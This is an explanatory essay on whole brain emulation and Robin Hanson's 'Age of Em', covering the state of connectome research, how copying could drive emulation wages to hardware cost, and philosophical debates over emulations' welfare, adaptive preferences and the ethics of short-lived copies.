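# Would a society of brain emulations be a good future, and how should we judge futures that economic competition brings about?

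## What is the emulation future, and why might people drift into it?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Engineers would scan the person's brain in enough detail to build software that thinks and behaves as that brain did. Nobody has managed this for a human, or even for a worm. The resulting mind would be an emulation, and anyone with a spare computer could copy it like any other software.

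The economic argument starts from the fact that emulations can be copied. If one emulation can do a job, a thousand copies can do a thousand such jobs for the price of the computers. Employers would have a strong incentive to make them, and emulations might soon do most of the world's work and outnumber biological humans without any government or electorate having decided that they should. Most discussion of this possibility goes back to the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), whose title shortens "emulation" to "em". Whether this future would be good depends on how the emulations would live, what others would owe them, how to weigh a huge number of new lives against the existing ones, and whether competition is any guide to what is worth having.

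### From a brain to a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match the outputs of what it models, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. The difference also matters morally. People who think an emulation could suffer usually reason that the same processes occur in it as in a suffering brain, and that reasoning doesn't apply to the diary model.

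To scan a brain for emulation, technicians fix it chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice under an electron microscope and use software to trace the neurons from one slice to the next. This destroys the brain and produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To turn the map into a working model, modellers also need to know how each type of cell responds to its inputs and how strong each connection is. That requires recordings from living brains or a way to infer function from structure. Finally, the model needs a computer powerful enough to run it and a body, virtual or robotic, that supplies sights and sounds and carries out its movements.

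Hanson assumes all this succeeds and works out what would follow. An emulation copied into blank hardware becomes two people with the same memories and habits, who then grow apart as their experiences differ. All the copies descended from one scanned person form a copy family, which Hanson calls a "clan". Emulations can also run at different speeds. Hanson estimates that the cost of running one is proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times it, so an emulation with money can buy more subjective time (time as the emulation experiences it). At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson takes to be typical, an emulation experiences more than two and a half years in one calendar day.

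This allows working arrangements with no human counterpart. A firm can train one worker for years and then copy the trained worker as often as it likes. It can also use short-term copies, Hanson's "spurs", which start at the beginning of a workday and retire or stop running for good by the end of it. Hanson expects short-term copies to do most of the work, because they cut costs by a factor of two or three. In *Book Review: Age of Em*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives an example of how such copies could be useful. A surgeon sleeps well one night, and the hospital starts a fresh copy from that rested state whenever the previous copy gets tired, so the surgeon never needs to sleep again.

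### Hanson's scenario

Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, then applies standard results from physics, computer science and above all economics until a detailed and consistent picture emerges. When the analysis requires a number, Hanson picks the most likely value or the one that keeps the analysis simplest. The result is a default future, the one that would happen under competition with little regulation or coordination, and one can accept it as a baseline without liking it.

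In this future, emulations crowd into a few dense, hot cities, where they live mostly in virtual reality and work perhaps twelve hours of every subjective day. Biological humans live comfortably on the margins. Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive copy families, whose members are about as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists or heads of state. The economy doubles every few weeks. Hanson estimates this rate in two ways, from the time today's factories would need to produce their own mass in machinery and from how growth sped up between the foraging, farming and industrial eras. If the economy doubled every three weeks, it would double about seventeen times a year and end the year more than 100,000 times larger. Today's economy doubles about once in fifteen years. The same historical trend suggests that the whole era would last only a year or two before something else replaced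 it, though an emulation running at the typical speed would experience that as one or two thousand years. A trend with only three eras in it is weak evidence for that figure, so it seems best to read "a year or two" as "surprisingly short".

Hanson said he hoped his analysis would usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if its key assumptions held, and at least 10% whether or not they did. Alexander admired the book but thought its method shaky because Hanson often assumes that a more competitive world will settle on the most efficient institutions. John Watkins, an engineer whom Hanson cites as a successful forecaster, reasoned in the same way when he predicted in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q. Alexander counted eight of Watkins's 28 predictions as even somewhat right. This objection weakens the finer details of Hanson's forecast, such as which kinds of people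 marry or how cities auction their land. It weakens the argument about wages less, because that argument assumes only that people make copies when copies are profitable.

### How pay falls to the price of a computer

Suppose Ana is an accountant whose work is worth $100,000 a year to an employer, and a computer that can run her as an emulation costs $1,000 a year to rent, including power and cooling. The first emulated Ana leaves a surplus of $99,000 a year for her and her backers to share, so somebody soon makes more copies. Each new copy does slightly less valuable work than the one before, because employers fill the best positions first. If every copy lowers the going rate for all of them by one dollar, copying stays profitable until there are 99,000 Anas, each earning only the $1,000 a year that her computer costs.

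That happens if anyone may copy Ana. If she controls her own copying, she will do much better, because she can stop making copies early. Her family's total surplus is greatest at 49,500 copies and a wage of $50,500. Past that point, each new copy costs the existing ones more than it earns.

A second scan upsets this. Once another accountant, just as good, starts to sell copies, Ana's restraint mostly makes room for the rival. Economists have a standard model of sellers who each choose how much to supply while taking the others' quantities as given (it goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1838). Applied here, with *n* equally good copy families, it gives a yearly wage of

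1,000 + 99,000 / (*n* + 1) dollars.

| Competing copy families | Copies in total | Yearly pay per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49,500 | $50,500 |
| 2 | 66,000 | $34,000 |
| 10 | 90,000 | $10,000 |
| 32 | 96,000 | $4,000 |
| 1,000 | about 98,900 | about $1,100 |

So in the example 32 rival families are enough to bring pay within a factor of four of the hardware rent. Hanson gives the same factor of four for almost all wages in the economy, and expects it by the time engineers have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful tweaks to emulated minds. A whole economy plausibly needs more scans than the toy example does, since it has many occupations to fill and some families will be better at a given job than others. Either way workers end up near a subsistence wage, one that only just covers the cost of keeping the worker running. (What such a wage buys is a separate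 matter. An emulation can go without food and still dine in a virtual palace, so low pay need not mean a miserable life.)

Growth raised wages after the industrial revolution because machines and know-how accumulated faster than people did. It wouldn't do so in Hanson's economy, because factories can produce labour as fast as any other kind of capital. When work becomes more valuable, the number of workers catches up within weeks. Cheaper computers don't help either, because they lower the cost of running an emulation, and wages fall towards that cost. Hanson still expects wages to make up a larger share of world income, but that share would be divided among a great many workers.

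### Why no one has to choose it

Nobody in this story chooses the outcome. The employer hires the cheapest accountant who can do the job, and the owner of the computers rents them to whoever pays. An emulation can refuse terms it dislikes, but then another family takes the work.

Refusal also has very little effect on what the population is like, because the people who refuse leave few copies. Suppose 1,000 people are scanned. 990 of them never allow more than ten copies of themselves, while the other ten set no limit and reach a million copies each. The 990 then have at most 9,900 copies in total and the other ten have ten million, so about 99.9% of emulations descend from the 1% of people who had no objection. Alexander makes this point about short-term copies, arguing that philosophers may dispute whether ending such a copy is a death, but some people will sincerely think it isn't, and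 they are the ones who will volunteer.

Even the legal status of emulations would affect wages less than one might expect. Hanson notes that slavery would be possible, but owners would gain little from it because free emulations would already work for little more than the cost of renting their hardware.

Governments could limit copying, and Hanson grants that strong global coordination would prevent the outcome, though this would require surveillance that would be hard to manage. If one country limited copying alone and its output stayed flat while its neighbours' doubled every three weeks, their output would grow about 400-fold relative to its own in six months. Its leaders might think the emulation economy a calamity and still reasonably decide that they have to join it.

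Hanson calls the resulting wages "Malthusian", after Thomas Robert Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until poverty checks it, and adds that most humans before industry lived on such wages. Historians are warier of the model. Bret Devereaux, a historian of Rome, grants in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* that general poverty must follow if population grows exponentially, resources grow only linearly and time is unlimited. But he argues that these premises were all somewhat wrong, and that the long run was too long to matter much. Agrarian populations grew slowly, and new techniques, trade, invasion or plague usually changed conditions before population reached the limit of its resources. World population never levelled off after farming began. Then societies grew rich and birth rates fell. Devereaux adds that two societies at the same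 limit can have very different living standards. A peasant on 3,000 calories a day is better off with a tiled roof, decent pottery and water from an aqueduct than in a thatched hut without them.

The point about time mostly doesn't apply to emulations. Making a new emulation takes only as long as building a computer, so an equilibrium that Roman Italy never reached could arrive within a season. The argument also doesn't need a fixed resource like Malthus's land. Even if computers multiply as fast as workers, pay will still fall to the rent, provided that copying is free and copy families compete. But both conditions depend on institutions, and Devereaux's cases are a good reason to distrust a model that holds institutions fixed while everything else changes. If one company owned the only good scans, or the copy families formed a lasting cartel, the economy would belong in the top row of the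 table, not the bottom.

### How close the technology is

By the end of 2026 neuroscientists had complete maps of the nervous systems of worms and flies, but nothing comparable for people. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the largest map in September, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026), two members of the project at Google, count over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections in it. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many, and they write that modelling a human brain "remains out of reach".

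The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show individual connections is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it filled 1.4 petabytes of storage (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Software found about 16,000 cells in it, and in the original release human experts had checked 104 of them, at more than three and a half hours per neuron. Checking a whole brain at that rate would take about 150 million working years, so mapping one is conceivable only with automation. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 a neuron, one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

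Recording brain activity is further behind than mapping, and the obstacle is physical. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell detail. The best results are around 80% in zebrafish larvae and half in the worm *C. elegans*, mostly at speeds too slow to catch individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues see no way to record nearly all of a human brain's neurons at once in this detail with current or near-future technology. They propose learning from small animals how brain structure determines function, then applying what is learned to a map of a human brain. No one knows yet whether that will work, or whether the map would have to include details such as glial cells, hormones or individual proteins.

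Computing power is the smallest obstacle to brain emulation. A group led by Lu has already run a network of 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its connections were statistical estimates from ordinary brain imaging, so the run tested the computing system without emulating any actual person's brain.

News coverage and social media in 2026 sometimes gave a more optimistic impression because of demonstrations with simulated fly brains. In March the company Eon Systems put a model of the fly brain in charge of a virtual body with 87 joints, and the virtual fly walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and ate. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that the model has almost no learning or internal states such as hunger, that separately trained controllers move the legs,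 and that the team chose by hand how brain activity should translate into movement. After the September map came out, hobbyists set up simulated fly brains to play video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code where it was available and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber fly had overlearned a single track and made little use of what it saw. A connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but leaves out their exact strength and delay and the electrical properties of the cells. The brain model that Eon started from gives every neuron the same properties and scales every connection by one constant, which its makers found by trial and error. By the definition above, these are simulations that include some of a real brain's wiring.

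In autumn 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie asked 312 neuroscientists when brain emulation might be achieved, and reported the results in *What are memories made of?* (2025). The median answers for a 50% chance were 2045 for *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human, with a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200. These dates are uncertain, because only 7% of the general neuroscientists and 12% of the memory specialists replied, and the answer options jumped from 2095 to 2125. The same respondents gave a median probability of 40% that a well-preserved brain would contain enough information for an emulation, even in theory. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a more hopeful estimate of "likely a few decades away". Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly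 on emulation, so a large increase in funding could change the date considerably.

### Emulations probably won't come first

The whole scenario also depends on emulations arriving well before other kinds of AI reach human level. Based on the pace of progress when he wrote, Hanson expected other AI to be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrived, which would leave a long period in which emulated humans were the best workers available.

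Hanson's expectation that emulations would arrive before human-level AI now looks wrong. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long they take a human. On its original plot this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the plot with much longer tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models do less well where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and that models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. So AI that matches humans across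 the board is still some way off. But emulation seems further off, since the largest complete brain map is of a fly and the median expert doesn't expect emulation until the next century. For emulations to come first, AI would have to stall for decades or brain science would have to speed up enormously. The most likely cause of such a speed-up is AI, which already does much of the tracing of neurons, and in that case capable AI would still have come first.

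If it does, much of Hanson's forecast loses its basis. An employer with a cheap AI accountant has no reason to rent hardware for an entire human brain, so the demand that Hanson expects to produce trillions of emulations may never appear. His predictions of 1,000 families of copies and twelve-hour workdays depend on that demand too. People might still build emulations for medical research, or to go on living after their bodies fail, but the number would then depend on how many people wanted them for such purposes and little on the labour market.

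The wage argument is more secure because it doesn't depend on Ana having once had a body. Pay falls to the hardware rent for any worker that others can copy freely, including an AI system, if it makes sense to speak of paying one. But we can doubt whether an AI system can be well or badly off at all. There is less doubt about an emulation, which by definition works as a human brain does, so philosophers have good reason to keep using emulations as the test case. The date of the first brain scan doesn't affect whether a great many modest lives could make up for the loss of fewer rich ones, or whether an outcome gains any merit from having won a competition. Claims about what emulations would enjoy or resent are less secure, because they depend on the emulations' human psychology and apply only if someone eventually makes emulations.

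## Would the emulations' lives be good for them?

An emulation on a subsistence wage would be poor, but Hanson doesn't think it would live as poor people usually do. Poor humans are often hungry, cold or ill, and many do exhausting work in dirty places. An emulation doesn't need food and has no joints to wear out, and computing a handsome office with a view should cost much less than computing the emulation who works there. In a passage quoted in the economist Bryan Caplan's hostile review for Econlib (2016), Hanson adds that most jobs would be at least modestly challenging, that time off would come with excellent entertainment, and that emulations could retire in comfort once they were no longer competitive. A review of Hanson's book on the blog Bayesian Investor suggests that one could just as plausibly call emulations rich people with high living expenses.

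Hanson adds that the productive people whom employers would copy tend to be happier than others. Some experimental evidence supports a link. In *Happiness and Productivity* (2015), Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi raised the mood of randomly chosen volunteers, for instance with a comedy clip, and then paid them by results for a simple task. The happier volunteers got about 12% more done. The experiment was one short laboratory session, but if anything like its result holds over a career, firms in a very competitive economy would want cheerful workers because they produce more.

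Other parts of the case are weaker. Hanson argues that poverty would not make emulations feel low in status, because most of them would be poor. But he also expects emulations to sort themselves into classes by speed, with the faster ones ranking higher, so workers who can't afford to think as fast as their bosses would presumably still feel low in status.

Caplan asks why owners wouldn't threaten emulations with hunger and pain. Hanson answers that employers almost never use pain today, so it probably does little to raise output in advanced jobs. Caplan replies that employers don't use it because free workers would quit. Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union used it freely on people who couldn't quit, and fear of execution strongly motivated even Stalin's nuclear scientists. So whether emulations have pleasant working conditions depends partly on whether they are free to leave, which depends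 on their rights as well as on economics.

Copying also offers an odd way to supply leisure with little loss of work. Alexander describes a worker who goes on holiday every day while a thousand fresh copies do the day's work and then end. Each copy remembers a life of almost constant holiday, so it starts work in a good mood, but it lives through only the working day. Whether the holiday counts as part of its life depends on whether we think the copy is the same person as the worker who took it.

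### Wanting to go on living

Long before the book, Hanson (1994) worked out in *If Uploads Come First* how low wages would shape the population. He imagined an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't much care whether there are more people like her, but someone offers to pay her for a copy. She might agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living on the wage it could expect. If lawyers agree only on these terms, every copy exists because somebody with exactly its tastes judged that its life would be worth living, which looks like good evidence that it is.

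But as copying drives down lawyers' pay, it also selects lawyers who, in Hanson's words, "value life even when life is hard", and the values of the few who started with the most extreme ones soon dominate.

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that this is a reason to distrust the evidence. The process would favour minds that cling to life, whether or not they enjoy it, and could fill the world with unhappy uploads who love being alive. Suppose Ben enjoys most of his days and won't let anyone copy him into a life he would find dreary. Cara is unhappy most of the time but can't bear the thought of not existing, so she agrees to every copy at any wage. Once pay has fallen far enough, all the new lawyers are copies of Cara. If a visitor asked a million of them whether they wanted to go on living, they would all sincerely say yes, but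 this would tell the visitor little about whether their lives were good, because people who would say no are no longer copied.

Cara's case is plausible, because people already go on living for reasons other than enjoyment, such as fear of dying or duty to their children. Changes in the brain can also increase wanting without increasing enjoyment. Susana Peciña, Kent Berridge and colleagues showed this in 2003 with mutant mice that had unusually high levels of dopamine. The mice ran faster than normal mice towards a sweet reward, but their facial reactions to the taste showed no extra pleasure.

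How worrying this is depends on how misery affects output. If the 12% effect carries over to whole careers, Ben gets more done than Cara on the same hardware, and employers will prefer him as long as he agrees to the terms. Cara displaces him only if pay falls below what contented people will accept, or if her unhappiness doesn't slow her down. Hanson can reply that a subsistence wage already buys an emulation comfortable surroundings, so Ben will probably agree. That seems plausible if Ben objects to squalor, but less so if he objects to the hours.

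The answer that Hanson actually gave Armstrong was about the past. If the wish to live is no evidence of a life worth living, then the same goes for all the animals and humans who have lived near subsistence, and it sounds as though Armstrong would prefer that they had never existed. Armstrong said he would rather their lives had been better than that there had been more of them. He would also gladly accept a future with no mathematicians and no copy of himself in it, if that avoided a world with little individual choice and a great deal of death. (Hanson's view was that copies could end all the time without anyone feeling much terror, since that depends on how they think about it.)

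Armstrong's reply shows which future he would choose, but it doesn't settle whether a medieval peasant's life was good for the peasant. Hanson's challenge doesn't justify the original inference either. Evolution favoured animals that struggled to stay alive whether or not they enjoyed their lives, so perhaps we should be less sure about past lives too. For the peasant, at least, we have other evidence, such as songs, festivals and jokes. Caplan also points out that parents whose child was going to live at subsistence would hardly feel better on hearing that almost every animal had done the same.

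### How far could employers alter a mind?

Armstrong's argument doesn't depend on tampering with minds, because ordinary human variation is enough to produce someone like Cara. Alexander worries more about what employers would do to the minds they already had.

In *Book Review*, Alexander starts from things doctors can already do. A high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil suppresses the sex drive, and Hanson himself thinks many of the most productive emulations might accept a similar adjustment. Stimulants such as Adderall improve concentration, and their main drawbacks, addiction and damage to health, hardly matter for a mind that has no body and can go back to a saved copy. So Alexander expects employers to keep everyone on a simulated stimulant permanently, until workers are physically unable to let their thoughts drift. The last step is wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's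 reward centres directly. Employers who controlled this stimulation could produce workers who never have, or want, a thought about anything except their task. Alexander considers this more abject than slavery, and he isn't sure what it would mean to call such workers conscious.

Hanson replied on his blog Overcoming Bias, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, that much of what looks like slack is part of working well. Breaks raise productivity even for people who are already motivated. People whose minds wander find hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to those who build relationships and follow office politics, and love and sex help to keep relationships going. All these habits evolved because they helped our ancestors to compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to strip them out. Hanson observed that Alexander held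 a demanding job as a psychiatrist and still found time to write long essays, and said that an emulation economy would have demand for many copies of him, "pretty much just as he is".

The point about breaks is less reassuring than it sounds, because it applies to workers who have to keep working through the day. In his book, Hanson estimates that mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest, so roughly a tenth of such a worker's day has to be rest. But a short-term copy, the kind that would do most of the work, can finish an hour's task without a break and then end. It also has little use for office friendships. The firm still needs a rested, sociable, well-informed person to copy, and Hanson's argument is fairly reassuring about that person's life. It is less reassuring about the copies' lives, although an hour of concentrated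 work with a fresh mind isn't obviously a bad hour.

Hanson and Alexander also make different assumptions about brain science. Hanson assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when emulations arrive, so engineers will find a limited set of useful tweaks but won't be able to reorganise a mind. He thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any big human capacity, and more likely to have weaker inclinations towards things like art, sex and parenting. Alexander's argument requires only crude tweaks, and he expects research to go quickly because experimenters could test each change on thousands of copies of one person and reload any that were damaged. Their disagreement is narrower than the tone of the exchange suggests, because both expect these inclinations to weaken and they differ over whether anything would stop the process there.

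On that question, Alexander seems to have the better argument about the long run. A reader commenting on Hanson's reply pointed out that a company only has to improve one emulation slightly for that emulation's copies to take over an industry. If researchers could license the improvement for 5% of the copies' wages, many people would go into that research. Emulated researchers would also get about a thousand years of work done in each calendar year, on subjects who ran just as fast, so brains seem unlikely to stay mysterious for long. This doesn't undermine Hanson's claim, however, because he offers no long-term assurances and says only that he can't see thoughtless workers being the most productive ones early on.

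The same dispute appears in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Hanson wrote that emulations would have surroundings that we would consider very luxurious. Another participant replied that emulations who cared about luxury would lose out to ones who didn't and who focused entirely on their work. Hanson conceded only that the surroundings mustn't be too distracting.

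Employers might not need to alter anyone. Caplan asks why they wouldn't just copy the most robot-like humans, people who work all the time, have hardly any personal life and never complain. If they did, the emulations would resemble Alexander's drugged workers, except that they would always have been that way and wouldn't need the drugs.

### Evidence from human lives

Some of Hanson's claims are about human psychology, so studies of humans bear on them. One such claim is that people can be satisfied with life on very little. For *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (2024), Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues interviewed 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries, asking them to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Nearly all of them lived from farming, fishing, herding or foraging, and most sites had estimated incomes below $1,000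 per person per year.

Average life satisfaction was 6.8. Site averages ranged from 5.1 among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, to 8.6 in the western highlands of Guatemala, and four sites were above 8. In the Gallup World Poll, which surveys most countries, only nations with a GDP above $40,000 per person averaged more than 7. Within the 19 sites, richer households were slightly more satisfied, but wealth accounted for only about 5% of the variation between individuals. Wealth and village together accounted for 35%.

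Part of the contrast with Gallup comes from the wording of the question. Gallup asks people to place themselves on a ladder between the worst and best possible life, and in the most recent comparison, national averages on that question were about a point lower than on a satisfaction question. Other studies give a mixed picture. *Happy without money*, a study of communities that use very little money in two countries, reports the highest satisfaction where people used it least. *Happy just because* found satisfaction only slightly above neutral among 474 adults from the Tsimane' of Bolivia, the Baka of Cameroon and the Punan of Borneo. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) argues from survey data that people in poverty don't share the romantic view of it.

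So low income doesn't rule out high satisfaction, which is all Hanson's argument needs. It is harder to tell whether emulations would have whatever makes some people satisfied despite low incomes. Health was the most prominent explanation people gave in *Happy just because*, and emulations would be healthy. But Galbraith and colleagues point to social support, trust, freedom, family and contact with nature. An emulation might have close colleagues and a convincing virtual forest, but it would have much less control over its day than a herder in Mongolia.

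A score of 6.8 also means little until we know where on the scale a life stops being worth living. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collected the attempts to locate this point by asking people, and the answers depend heavily on the question asked.

| What researchers asked about | Who answered | Neutral point (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Where life becomes worse than dying | 70 people in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
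| Where life is no longer worth living | 79 people in the UK | 1.26 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 |
| Where satisfied and dissatisfied balance | 128 people in the UK | 5.30 |
| The lowest acceptable level for an extra year of life | 101 people, probably in the UK | 6.05 |

The eight results they found average 2.82. Both the 1.26 and the 5.30 come from a single pilot, Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, whose researchers called their findings indicative only. The choice of neutral point matters a great deal. Thirty more years at 7 out of 10 add up to 150 points above neutral if the neutral point is 2, but only 60 if it is 5. Seven of the 19 communities would on average have lives not worth living if the neutral point were 6.05, and none would if it were 1.26.

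Dupret and Plant don't think a bigger survey would settle this, because the right neutral point depends on what wellbeing is. If it is happiness, 5 out of 10 on a happiness scale looks like the natural neutral point. If it is people's overall judgement of their lives, perhaps they can decide for themselves where the neutral point lies. For emulations, Armstrong's objection applies to this second option. Cara's copies would put the neutral point at or near 0, so all their lives would count as good, but the survey would be measuring what the market had selected them for.

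Long working hours are the other obvious test. In a study published in 2012, Marianna Virtanen and colleagues followed 2,123 British civil servants for almost six years. Among those who started in good mental health, people working eleven or more hours a day had about 2.4 times the odds of a later major depressive episode, compared with people working seven or eight. The estimate is imprecise (the confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 5.3), and Virtanen's group found a much smaller association in 2018 when it pooled 28 studies covering 189,729 people in 35 countries. In the pooled data, long hours, usually 55 or more a week, were associated with 14% higher odds of new depressive symptoms. The odds were 50% higher in Asia, and there was no association in North America.

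These studies are observational, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. They also apply poorly to emulations. The civil servants weren't selected for their exceptional love of twelve-hour days, as emulations would be, and some of the harm may come through lost sleep or neglected health, which an emulation could avoid. But if people become depressed because they miss their families, an accurate copy of a human brain probably will too. A low rate of depression among emulations wouldn't be very reassuring, because Hanson expects employers to replace depressed workers with versions saved before the trouble began, so the unhappy ones wouldn't appear in the statistics.

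### One contented worker

One copy of Ana, the accountant whose wages fell to the price of her computer, works twelve hours of every subjective day. She feels calm and absorbed at work, sleeps well, and has no interests apart from accounting. When a friend from the office asks what she would change about her life, she can't think of anything. Is her life good for her?

A hedonist thinks that a person's welfare consists of pleasant experience minus unpleasant experience. If Ana's hours feel good, her life is good, whether the feeling comes from solving a tax problem or from a setting that her employer adjusted. She would be better off if he turned the setting up. Alexander half concedes this when he describes a generously wireheaded workforce as a "lite version" of a world converted into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The hedonist's doubts would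 be about whether Ana actually feels content during the day, since a lack of complaints isn't enough.

Desire-satisfaction theorists think a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Ana wants to do accounts and does them. Even Cara may be doing all right on this view, because what she wants most is to stay alive, and she is. She presumably also wants to be less miserable, so how well her life goes depends on how strong each desire is. Armstrong's objection is therefore powerful if welfare depends on how life feels, but much weaker if it depends on getting what one wants.

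But this makes it too easy to improve someone's life. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines offering to make you addicted to a drug. The drug gives no pleasure, but you would wake every morning for the rest of your life with a very strong desire for it, and you would always have enough to satisfy that desire. If we simply add up satisfied desires, you should accept. Almost nobody would, and Parfit suggests judging by which whole life a person would prefer. An employer who gave Ana a craving for spreadsheets and then a supply of them would be doing much the same as the person offering the drug. But if Ana surveys the lives she might lead and prefers this one, the revised theory gives no reason to object.

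According to objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Typical lists include knowledge, achievement, friendship, play and the appreciation of beauty. Ana has skill, achievement and at least one friend, but no play, no art and no family. Most objective-list theorists would say that her life lacks important goods, though it might still be well worth living. Much of Alexander's unease seems to be about such missing goods. He grants that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds if everyone is happy working eighteen hours a day, but he still thinks that people have complicated values which such a world leaves out.

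The mathematician Paul Erdős came fairly close to living this way. He had no home, spouse or children, took amphetamines, and often worked nineteen hours a day. In 1979 he won a $500 bet with a friend by giving up the pills for a month, then complained that the bet had set mathematics back by a month. Few people who read about him conclude that his life went badly. But he had friends all over the world and chose his own problems, while Ana's employer chooses hers. On an objective-list theory, his friendships and his freedom to choose may account for a good deal of his life's value.

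These theories lead to similar judgments about most people's lives, because people tend to enjoy getting what they want, and tend to want friends and achievements. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that many moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. One such assumption is that pleasure, desire and the goods on the list overlap. An unaltered emulation would start with this overlap, and each tweak Alexander describes would weaken it.

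### Preferences that fit the job

Someone might still suspect that Ana wants so little because so little is on offer. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has it because their options are poor. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that he didn't want them. The economist Amartya Sen worried that people in lasting poverty or subjection may cut their desires down to what seems possible and then report being fairly satisfied. If we take such reports at face value, deprivation looks harmless. The worry also applies to surveys of poor communities, although outsiders can easily mistake a different way of life for a deprived one.

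Whether it applies to Ana depends on how she came to be like this. Perhaps the human Ana loved accounts from childhood and turned down every invitation to do anything else, and employers copied her for that reason. Then nobody's desires shrank, and her preferences are no more adaptive than Erdős's were. We might wish employers had copied someone with a fuller life, but that compares two different people, so it belongs with the problem of how to add up and compare whole populations. Suppose instead that the original Ana liked hiking and was in love, and her employer weakened both interests before putting her copies to work. Then someone lost something, and the present Ana's contentment doesn't cancel the loss. Or she may have gradually stopped caring about hiking because a twelve-hour day left no time for it, which would be almost exactly Sen's case.

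Researchers could investigate this more directly with emulations than with humans. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save archive copies of themselves every five subjective minutes. A researcher could restart Ana from a copy made before her interests narrowed, let her live one year with short hours and another with long ones, and ask which she preferred. John Stuart Mill proposed comparing pleasures in roughly this way, by asking people who had experienced both. The method wouldn't work so well for Cara, who would want to go on living after either year. The researcher would have to ask her how each year had felt and compare her answers with her brain activity, all of which whoever ran the computer could observe.

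## What would be owed to a mind that can be copied, altered and deleted?

At nine in the morning, a new copy of Ana, the accountant, starts work on a company's tax return. She finishes at ten, hands over the return and ends. Even if she enjoyed the hour, this may still have wronged her, though there would be nothing to regret if all that mattered were how well lives go. Most people think it is possible to wrong someone without making their life worse overall. A surgeon who secretly takes a patient's spare kidney has wronged the patient, even if the patient never notices and lives happily to ninety. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a philosophical paper on the moral status of AI systems, warns that we could seriously wrong such systems by treating them as if only their pleasures and pains counted. The warning applies with more force to an emulation of an adult human, who would have a person's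 memories, plans and views about what others may do to her.

### An hour's work, then the end

Hanson expects emulations to regard an ending like this as "a part of them they choose not to remember" rather than as a death. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a similar experience with sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour but erased his memory of the second half. If he solved a practical problem in that half hour, he had to leave himself a letter, as though writing to somebody else. Ana's copy does much the same when she hands over the tax return.

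Unlike the copy, Parfit woke up the next morning, but his own theory implies that this difference matters less than it seems. He imagines surgeons moving each half of a person's brain into a new body, so that two people wake up with the old memories and character. They can't both be the original person, because they are two different people. Yet the operation would have counted as survival if only one half had lived, so it would be odd to call it as bad as death when both do. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is the continuation of memories, intentions and character, whether or not the person who has them is the same one. Ana, still at her desk at ten o'clock, has everything the copy had except one hour. Cold Takes' *What counts as death* takes a similar view of teleportation, and finds the puzzles less troubling once life projects and relationships are safe.

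Some people will reject this because they think a person is a particular stream of experience, or a particular running brain. On that view, the copy's stream stops at ten, and Ana's survival does the copy no more good than a twin's would. No experiment could settle the dispute, because both sides agree about everything an observer could record.

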